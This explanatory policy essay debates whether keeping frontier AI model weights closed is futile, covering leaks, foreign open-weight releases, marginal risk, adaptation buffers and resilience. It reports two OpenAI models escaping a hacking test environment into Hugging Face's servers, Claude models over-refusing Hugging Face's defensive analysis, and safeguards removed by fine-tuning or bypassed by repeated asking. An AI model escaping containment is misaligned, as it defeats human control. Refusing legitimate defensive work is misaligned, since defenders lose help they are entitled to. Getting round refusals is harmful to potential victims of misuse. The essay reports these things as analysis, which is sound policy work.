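# Is It Futile to Keep Frontier AI Models Closed?

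## What a closed model is and what "futile" can mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. The companies that build them mostly keep them closed, which means people and businesses can send requests to the model over the internet, but the model itself stays on computers that the company controls. Critics call this futile because they think the models will leak, competitors will build equivalents, or developers abroad will publish equivalents for anyone to download. Defenders answer that even a few months' delay gives society time to prepare, and some think companies and governments can keep the most dangerous abilities out of general circulation for much longer.

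Governments have to take a side on this. In the summer of 2026, the US administration was considering extending its scrutiny of new American models to downloadable Chinese ones, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies signed an open letter warning against "premature restrictions".

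### Weights and degrees of openness

A trained AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out close to random. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, and the weights contain most of what that money buys.

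Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without knowing how its makers trained it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. Running the model is harder because it takes a server full of specialised chips, owned or rented.

A closed model's weights stay with the developer, while an open-weight model's weights can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. Both groups vary in how much access developers give, and the table below condenses the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In the table, an API is a connection that lets other people's software send requests to the model, and fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a purpose by training it further on new examples.

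| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Can the developer withdraw the model? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Nothing | Yes | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model in the developer's own app | Yes | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Yes | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | Yes | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
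| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | No | DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 |
| Fully open source | Also study and reuse the training data and code | No | Ai2's OLMo |

News coverage often calls any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong because someone who has only the weights cannot see the training data or rebuild the model. James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute, calls a weights-only release "open distribution". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for information about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this standard. Some models are fully open. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives OLMo as an example, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released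 its weights, data and training code.

The distinction matters little for the spread of dangerous abilities, because the abilities are in the weights. It matters more for the benefits, because an outside scientist who wants to know how training data shaped a model's behaviour gets limited help from a weights-only release. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

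### Why publication cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

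A larger withdrawal followed on 12 June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the order unjustified, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated the same day, announced that it was disabling both models for every customer. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable was back by 1 July. The order could take effect only because the weights had stayed on machines that Anthropic controlled.

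Once the weights are public, the developer's protections fail one after another. Many safeguards are separate programs that read each request and each answer and block the dangerous ones. They run on the developer's servers, and someone running the weights at home simply leaves them out. Other safeguards sit inside the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning on a set of examples in which the model complies can reverse that training, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already altered to disable their safeguards. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused. The testers asked again a few times and it complied, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the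 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to supervise its use. The operator of a closed service can look for patterns of abuse, check who its customers are and ban some of them. Anthropic keeps 30 days of customer data from Fable for this purpose. It also concedes that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A closed model can therefore still be misused, but its developer can notice a successful attack, stop it and fix the vulnerability for all users at once.

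A few obstacles to misuse remain after a model is published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take it down, which stops casual users but not people who already have a copy or know where to find one. Computing power is a more serious barrier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the added risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and removing the model's refusals would not expose it. Casper and colleagues report good results from this for biological weapons knowledge, although one attempt on gpt-oss had little effect. It is unclear whether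 the method can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can therefore open a closed model at any later date but can never close it again. This gives some reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, though waiting also has drawbacks.

### What a developer can hold back

People who talk about "keeping AI closed" tend to merge three decisions: whether to publish the weights, whether to let the public use the model, and whether to build the next one. Anthropic decided each differently in 2026. It kept the weights of its Claude models private throughout the year. It first gave selected users access to Mythos, and later offered the public Fable, which Bove describes as having the same underlying capabilities with more guardrails. By the end of November it had paused model launches. It had also delayed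 pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

These measures guard against different risks. Withholding the weights preserves the developer's control but does not stop customers from misusing the service. Withholding public access prevents that misuse, but a thief can still steal the weights, and the developer can still use the model to help build a stronger one. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable addresses this last risk. Delaying the training run leaves nothing to steal or misuse for now, but it also delays the model's benefits and lets rivals who do not delay catch up.

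Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It does not mean stopping or pausing AI development, which its best-known advocate, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Someone can think it pointless to hide weights and still favour pacing, or the reverse, so anyone arguing that closure is futile has to specify which of the three decisions they mean.

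### How a closed capability gets out

The most direct route is a leak or theft, in which an employee or an intruder copies the file. The original model gets out, possibly before the public has heard of it and without any of its external safeguards. It may not reach everyone, since a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret.

In recreation, another developer trains a model of equal ability without stealing the original. It does this through its own research or partly by distillation, which means training on the original's outputs. The new model can be just as closed as the first, in which case two companies have the capability but the public still does not.

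In the third route, a foreign developer publishes the weights of a comparable model from a country where the first developer's government has no authority. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that this differs little from ordinary recreation. Moonshot began selling the model through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on 4 November, so for twelve days Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closed model that Moonshot could have withdrawn. American companies also publish weights, but Congress can pass laws that bind them, which is why arguments for futility rely so heavily on China.

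On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available closed model on a composite index of AI benchmarks, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the public one.

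### Three claims inside one word

People who call closure futile may mean that it gains no time at all, which is clearly true for some models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model performed about as well as open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot that were already public. On that measure, withholding it would have delayed nobody. For a model well ahead of everything downloadable, the claim holds only if the weights leak almost at once or a downloadable equivalent is about to appear.

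Or they may mean that closure gains time but cannot last. A closed developer that keeps improving its models may stay four months ahead indefinitely. But if open-weight models keep following four months behind, any particular capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, becomes public four months after a closed model first reaches it, however far the frontier has moved on by then.

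The remaining claim is that the time closure gains is not worth the harm it does. The drawbacks are substantial. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires direct access to weights. Hospitals or firms that must keep data on their own premises cannot use a model hosted on someone else's server, and speakers of minority languages depend on outsiders who are free to adapt a model for them. Landay worries most that a handful of companies decide who may use the most capable systems and at what price. Landay also takes the June suspension as a warning that governments can use access to closed models as a bargaining chip with one another. People who agree on how much time closure gains could still disagree about whether it is worth these drawbacks.

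The claims are easy to confuse because evidence for the one about permanence sounds like evidence for the other two. Suppose that in February a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw in the software that runs power stations, and its developer gives the software's makers access before anyone else. In June a foreign company publishes a model that can find the same flaws. (The four-month gap is realistic. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the hacking skills of a closed model from that February on short tasks.) By June the makers have repaired the flaws and the power stations have installed the repairs. Closure kept the ability from the public for four months and then permanently stopped doing so, as the critics said it would. But the repairs remain, and their benefit far outweighs what the public lost by waiting four months for a downloadable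 model. If the power stations had put off installing the repairs until August, the delay would have achieved almost nothing.

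## The case that keeping models closed is futile

In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He thought that closing models to keep them from China, as some Americans wanted, would fail because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop a serious theft. He predicted that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's rivals would have the best AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would not.

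People still argue that keeping models closed is futile, but they now point less to espionage and more to Chinese developers who publish their weights. Most people making the argument have in mind a ban that Washington debated in the summer of 2026 and, according to Mozilla, decided against.

### What Meta has done since

A year after the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that because of the risks of superintelligence (AI beyond human ability), Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (2025). In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's open-source strategy.

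Meta returned to open-weight models in August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that run on a laptop, and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) suggests that the company may have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Muse Spark Open, only the second open-weight model in the Muse series, followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training, tests against the company's own risk thresholds and a licence with limited commercial terms. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta rated it below Muse Wonder, which it had launched three days earlier, so the company is still keeping its best model closed.

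Zuckerberg explains the policy in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. He writes that rivals copy innovations "within months", but that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He credits export controls on chips with slowing foreign developers. He also proposes that American developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers can start repairing critical systems early. He accepts that a company with a lead of more than a few months might take longer over new risks. These views imply that keeping models closed gains some time. Zuckerberg now objects to making the public wait, arguing that even a month's delay could endanger America's lead and that closed superintelligence would concentrate power.

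### From escape to futility

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever a closed model can do, people outside the company will soon be able to do as well, through a leak, recreation or foreign publication.
2. Until that happens, closure does harm. It concentrates power, hinders outside research and makes people depend on foreign models.
3. Closure therefore loses more than it gains.

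The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. Under the first premise, closure gains a limited number of months, but the benefit of those months could still outweigh the harm of closure. A critic therefore has to add that the number is close to zero, that nobody will use the time well, or that the harm is very large. The critics of 2026 differ in which of these claims they make.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI with malware rather than uranium. Governments can track uranium because it is scarce and physical. Malware spreads by copying, and companies defend against it without expecting to eliminate it. The centre wants AI policy to resemble cybersecurity and fraud prevention instead of nonproliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous capability out of most hands indefinitely. That case only requires showing that closure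 cannot last, which someone who wants a six-month delay can accept.

Kristian Stout makes the fuller case in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), on the centre's blog. Stout's main point is that copying weights costs almost nothing and that copies of the open models are already all over the world. Stout expects a ban to fail legally as well. Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List, the US government's register of restricted foreign companies, limits what Americans may export to it but does not stop an American from downloading its model. A ban on the file itself would conflict with an exemption for informational materials in the emergency-powers law that the government would probably use. Yet Stout also writes that export controls "at best" buy time and that their value depends on how the United States uses that time, which is close to what defenders of delay believe. Stout also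 wants developers to secure their laboratories and watch their APIs for abuse, which would be pointless if closing a model achieved nothing.

*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, comes nearer to claiming that closure gains no time at all. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to a small number of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Within weeks, according to R Street, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got results comparable to Mythos's on the same programs by running many older, weaker open-weight models side by side. Aisle likened this to "a thousand adequate detectives" replacing one brilliant one. If this works in general, the ability spread despite Anthropic's restriction. But the two firms were searching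 programs in which Mythos was already known to have found flaws, which made the search much easier. A better test would use programs that nobody had yet examined with Mythos.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia and others also signed in July, asks the government not to prohibit open weights, but does not claim that keeping models closed is futile. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that the benefits are larger. The more than two hundred organisations that signed include OpenAI and Google, which keep their own best models closed, but not Anthropic. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) takes much the same view and treats open and closed models as complementary. Both have to show that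 restriction does more harm than good, which does not require showing that capabilities will escape.

Most of the 2026 critics are arguing against a law that would ban downloading Kimi K3. Such a law might be unenforceable and harmful even if Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos gained several useful months, so arguments against it don't prove that holding back a model is futile.

### What closure costs

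Zuckerberg worries mainly about concentrated power. Meta's essay gives the example of one person who has a superintelligent lawyer and wins in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Zuckerberg reasons the same way about hacking. One person with superhuman skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, people would use it to secure their own systems. On this view, the most dangerous outcome is for a company to train powerful models and keep them to itself.

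The comparison with lawyers works better than the one with hackers, because in court the two sides meet on the same day, before a judge. An attacker needs only one flaw in one system, while defenders have to find the flaw, write the repair and get everyone to install it, so giving both sides the same tools does not give them an equal chance. Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. But defenders will have better models only if somebody holds those models back for a while.

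Concentration also depends on how a company closes its model. If it sells access to everyone, customers can use the model, but the company sets the terms and can raise prices or refuse service. If it keeps the model for internal use, outsiders can't use it at all. Brookings adds the political risk that a few dominant companies will shape regulation to keep new competitors out.

When models stay closed, outside researchers also lose the chance to do safety research that needs the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, they lose the most realistic safety tests as well, in which a team attacks a model with the same public tools real attackers would use.

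An incident in July 2026 illustrates this drawback. Two OpenAI models broke out of the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and got into the servers of Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The staff then used a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which Brookings reports helped them work out what had happened. The immediate cause of the refusals was a clumsy safeguard, and a closed developer could exempt verified defenders from it. But Hugging Face would have needed that exemption during an emergency, while a company with its own copy of a model doesn't need a developer's permission.

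American critics of keeping models closed warn most often about dependence on China. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The R Street Institute argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will use what is available rather than wait for Washington to settle its access policies. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It says the tariffs raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere.

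OpenRouter's figures cover only traffic that passes through it, so they are weak evidence about businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. American companies also publish weights. By Raschka's December estimates, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. That lag is a modest drawback for most users, though it would grow if Meta and Amazon stopped publishing weights.

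Open models also save users money. Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, a policy research institute, describes an American founder who cut a personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing by switching to open models. *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* (Frank) gives cost as the reason Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, moved from a Claude model to a cheaper one from DeepSeek. These savings come from models that are good enough for routine work, so a policy that held back only the few most capable models for a few months would preserve them, while a general ban on open weights would not.

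### The fastest route sets the delay

Closure keeps a capability from the public until the quickest route around it succeeds. In a hypothetical case, a closed model's weights would leak onto the internet after 12 months, another American company would recreate and publish the model after 18, and a foreign company would publish an equivalent after 5. The public would get the capability after 5 months, and the other two numbers would make no difference. The table shows what happens when one of the three numbers changes.

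| Hypothetical case | Leak | Domestic recreation | Foreign publication | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Perfect security | Never | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Foreign publication comes four months later | 12 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| No foreign publication | 12 | 18 | Never | 12 |

In the first case, even heavy spending on security by the developer gains the public nothing, while anything that holds up foreign publication by four months adds four months to the delay. This gives critics the easier argument, since they need only one short route and defenders have to deal with all of them. For the same reason, the case for futility can weaken quickly. The R Street Institute itself notes that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the delay in the example would rise from 5 months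 to 12 and would then depend on the developer's security.

Security has some value even before then, because nobody knows the times in advance. Suppose foreign publication is equally likely to take 2 months or 8, and a leak equally likely to take 3 or 21. The averages are still 5 and 12. If the two are unrelated, the four combinations give delays of 2, 2, 3 and 8 months, which average 3.75. Perfect security would raise the average to 5, because it prevents the leak at month 3 when no foreign equivalent would appear until month 8.

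Whether closure is futile also depends on whom the developer wants to keep out. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter was about a hostile government, which doesn't need to wait for publication if it can steal the weights. If its spies succeed in one month, closure delays that government by only a month, but may still keep the model from criminals for five months. So even if the espionage argument is entirely right, it shows only that closure fails against capable states, and a company may still have good reason not to publish the weights.

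### When a release adds little danger

Critics of restriction often argue from marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the added risk of releasing a model openly compared with the alternatives that already exist. Zuckerberg made a simple version of this argument in his 2024 letter, saying the starting point should be whether a model helps someone do more harm than a quick internet search would. By this reasoning, releasing a model adds little risk if the dangerous information it provides is already widely available.

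Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first specifies the threat, such as a novice making a biological weapon, and then asks how large the risk is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst next gives evidence of how much risk the open model adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which summarises the method, notes that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied it to existing studies of the risks and in many cases found the evidence lacking.

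Frank applies the same reasoning to biological and other weapons of mass destruction. An attacker needs laboratory access, materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to get past companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Closed models provide much of the same written help through their APIs, and foreign open models stay available whatever Congress does to American developers. Frank concludes that Congress should strengthen biosecurity directly. This argument is hard to rebut when an open model is no better than what people can already download, which is roughly what OpenAI found when it tested gpt-oss-120b before release. But the benefits of releasing such a model are also smaller, since people who already have an equivalent mostly gain a lower price or a supplier they trust more.

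The argument fails at the frontier, where no downloadable equivalent exists. Frank can then compare the open release only with a closed service, whose operator can act against misuse. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that this control works, since people do get around safeguards. That is a good reason to measure the difference, which may be small if the service is badly protected. But when Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations in April, there was no public service to compare an open release with. Publishing the weights would have given everyone whatever Mythos could do beyond existing models, with no operator to intervene.

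This argument also fails when every developer relies on it. Suppose each new open-weight model adds 5 per cent to the risk from the best one already available, and every developer regards 5 per cent as acceptable. After ten releases, the risk has grown by 63 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem. A developer can avoid it by checking each release against a fixed limit as well as against the previous release. Tse and colleagues argue that such limits should be stricter for open weights than for closed models, because the developer cannot add protections after release.

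Expecting a rival to publish a dangerous model can also lead a developer to publish its own. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer have equally dangerous unpublished models, and each reasons that the other is about to publish, so its own release will add nothing. Both publish, which makes both predictions correct, although the capability would have stayed closed if both had waited. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss-120b with models that anyone could already download, but these two developers can only guess what a rival will do.

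## The case for delay, for lasting restriction, and for resilience

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees with the critics that dangerous AI capabilities will spread. She still wants companies to hold back their most capable models for a time so that the rest of society can prepare, but she argues against restricting these capabilities permanently.

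### Delay

Toner starts from an argument she often hears from people who work on AI safety. AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, and at some point could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. The world has enough terrorists and criminals that some will try. Society cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. They conclude that the only answer is to prevent widespread access to the models. Toner accepts everything except the conclusion. She thinks permanent restriction would probably fail and would damage people's freedom.

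Toner's objection rests on how training costs change. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive over time, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, matching it quickly gets cheaper. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has what Toner calls a frontier target, and it can watch the few companies with the largest data centres. Stopping novices from hacking the power grid is a fixed-capability target, because the skill needed to attack the grid does not rise when a better model comes out. Each year, more people can therefore build or run a model that has that skill.

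Suppose that in the first year five companies can train such a model, and inspectors can visit all five. A few years later five hundred firms and universities can train one, and eventually anyone with a gaming computer can run one. Toner writes that the step from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip often takes only a couple of years. Each year the inspectors would have to intrude on more people, and would still miss more of them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already given a similar warning, citing an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

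The same policy can therefore work for one target but not the other. Export controls on chips can limit how many companies assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model may need, but they cannot stop someone from setting up eight chips in a basement.

Toner calls the time between a clear forecast of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can help water and power companies rework their security, build the newest models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Much of this work needs no AI. Toner offers these measures as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

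Governments and companies can lengthen a buffer by delaying its end or starting it sooner. Developers delay the end when they keep a new model private, which Toner supports. Better forecasting makes the buffer start sooner. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

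Suppose evaluators predict in January that AI will soon find serious flaws in power-station software. A closed model does so in July, and an open-weight model follows in November. The buffer is ten months, and closure accounts for the last four. A forecast two months earlier or an open-weight release two months later would lengthen it to twelve. The later months are probably more useful, because operators can hire staff and plan for blackouts throughout the buffer, but they can use the closed model to find and repair the flaws only after July.

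Attackers are likely to make use of a new model sooner than defenders. In *Helen Toner* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner compared a disaffected teenager in a basement with the thousands of American companies that run critical infrastructure. The teenager can use a new model soon after its release, while the companies have to work through very old code, some of it in industrial equipment they rarely update. So even if AI helps defenders more in the long run, Toner expects a dangerous transition. Guerra (2026) applies similar reasoning to biology in *Newly created viruses are a warning*. Scientists have recently shown that AI can help produce novel viruses, and Guerra wants layers of defence in place before anyone demonstrates an effective AI-enabled weapon.

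Toner admits that buffers may be too short. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. If each threat takes a year of defensive work and a new one appears every three months, defenders will have four projects running at once, probably with much the same staff. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

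Her argument applies only to people misusing AI. Societies have long dealt with people who misuse powerful tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than humans. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control.

### Where society can interrupt an attack

Bernardi and colleagues worked out in more detail what adapting would involve. They describe a chain of five stages, from developing a capability to the damage it does. Most AI policy acts on the first two, by changing what developers build or who gets access. Adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the other three. They compare this with climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that still happens. The table applies the chain to an attack on a power grid, drawing partly on their examples.

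| Stage | What happens | What people can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find flaws in grid software | Avoid building the capability, or train the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | More people get access | Release the model in stages, or only through a monitored service |
| Use | A terrorist group turns the model on the grid | Avoidance: detect intruders early and prosecute them across borders |
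| Initial harm | Part of the grid goes down | Defence: repair flaws first and share warnings |
| Impact | Hospitals lose power | Remedy: keep backup generators and rehearse restarting the grid |

A hospital's backup generator works whether the attackers used a stolen model, a downloaded one or none at all. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, and they do not treat adaptation as a substitute for holding models back.

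They define resilience as society's capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. This cycle can be very slow. Governments and others took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after those dangers were widely understood. A delay of a few months is short by comparison, so some defences will come late. Late defences still have value; for example, a generator that arrives after the first attack helps in the second.

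### Lasting restriction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the kind of permanent restriction that Toner rejects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat governments and terrorists differently. A government has cities, an economy and data centres to lose, so its rivals can deter it by threatening retaliation or sabotage. A terrorist group may accept death, offers few targets for retaliation, and may act without anyone learning who was responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to stop such a group from getting a weapon, since threats are unlikely to stop it from using one. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), frontier developers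 and the British and American government institutes that assess AI risks now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

The argument also depends on attack being easier than defence. If a tool helps defenders more than attackers, giving it to everyone makes people safer, and there is little reason to restrict it. An engineered virus is the clearest case where attack is easier, because one person can release it, while a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute.

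The plan has three parts. Compute security means tracking advanced AI chips and keeping them from people who might misuse them, which makes it harder to recreate a dangerous model. Information security means protecting the weights from thieves and insiders. AI safeguards are technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack. Outsiders can't easily judge how good the safeguards are. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) objects that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and need not publish the results.

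Lasting restriction, like any form of closure, is vulnerable to foreign publication. It can last only if chip controls hold foreign developers back or their governments agree to prevent publication. Such an agreement is conceivable, since the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and China has its own reasons to fear terrorists with engineered viruses. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is released, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips needed to run the largest models are one candidate.

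In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models that significantly help amateurs to make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than well-protected closed models of the same ability. Almost all of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks the open models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent. An extra 0.1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths averages 30,000 a year, and the rest of the estimate presumably reflects the "somewhat more" and the possibility of a worse pandemic. Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain, largely because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

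If the figure is roughly right, a delay could save many lives even if nobody used it to prepare. Four months without the open-weight model would prevent about 33,000 deaths on average, provided that whatever ends the danger, such as much better biodefence, arrives on the same date either way.

Yet Greenblatt advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases. Open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control, and Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent, so even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths. Someone who accepts the same estimate of deaths but thinks a takeover very unlikely should draw the opposite conclusion. Greenblatt also thought that publishing weights would probably do more harm than good once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy and sustain themselves without human help.

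### Resilience instead of restriction

Sayash Kapoor, who helped devise the marginal-risk method, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. They do not rule out such measures, but they ask for stronger justification the more of these features a measure has.

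Kapoor and Narayanan think AI restrictions will rarely meet that standard, because they would impose heavy burdens and achieve little. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable, since bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material, and they put the gap between the frontier and what the public can use at a few months at most. A government that wanted restriction to last would have to ban or license open-weight models, and then limit API access to closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask where supporters of restriction would stop.

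They also recall that the American government once imposed export controls on encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The alternative Kapoor and Narayanan describe resembles how people dealt with the dangers of the internet. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested programs automatically and got better at installing fixes. For years, freely available tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders gained more because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of work to schools, hospitals and power grids, and to improve the screening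 of orders for synthetic biological material.

The comparison with older tools is weaker than it looks because those tools found flaws but left a skilled person to turn them into an attack. A model that can also write and carry out the attack would remove the protection that came from needing a skilled person. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, as the early internet did when teenagers could bring down leading websites. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They therefore disagree with Toner mostly about emphasis, and about how far a government can go before the remedy is worse than the danger.

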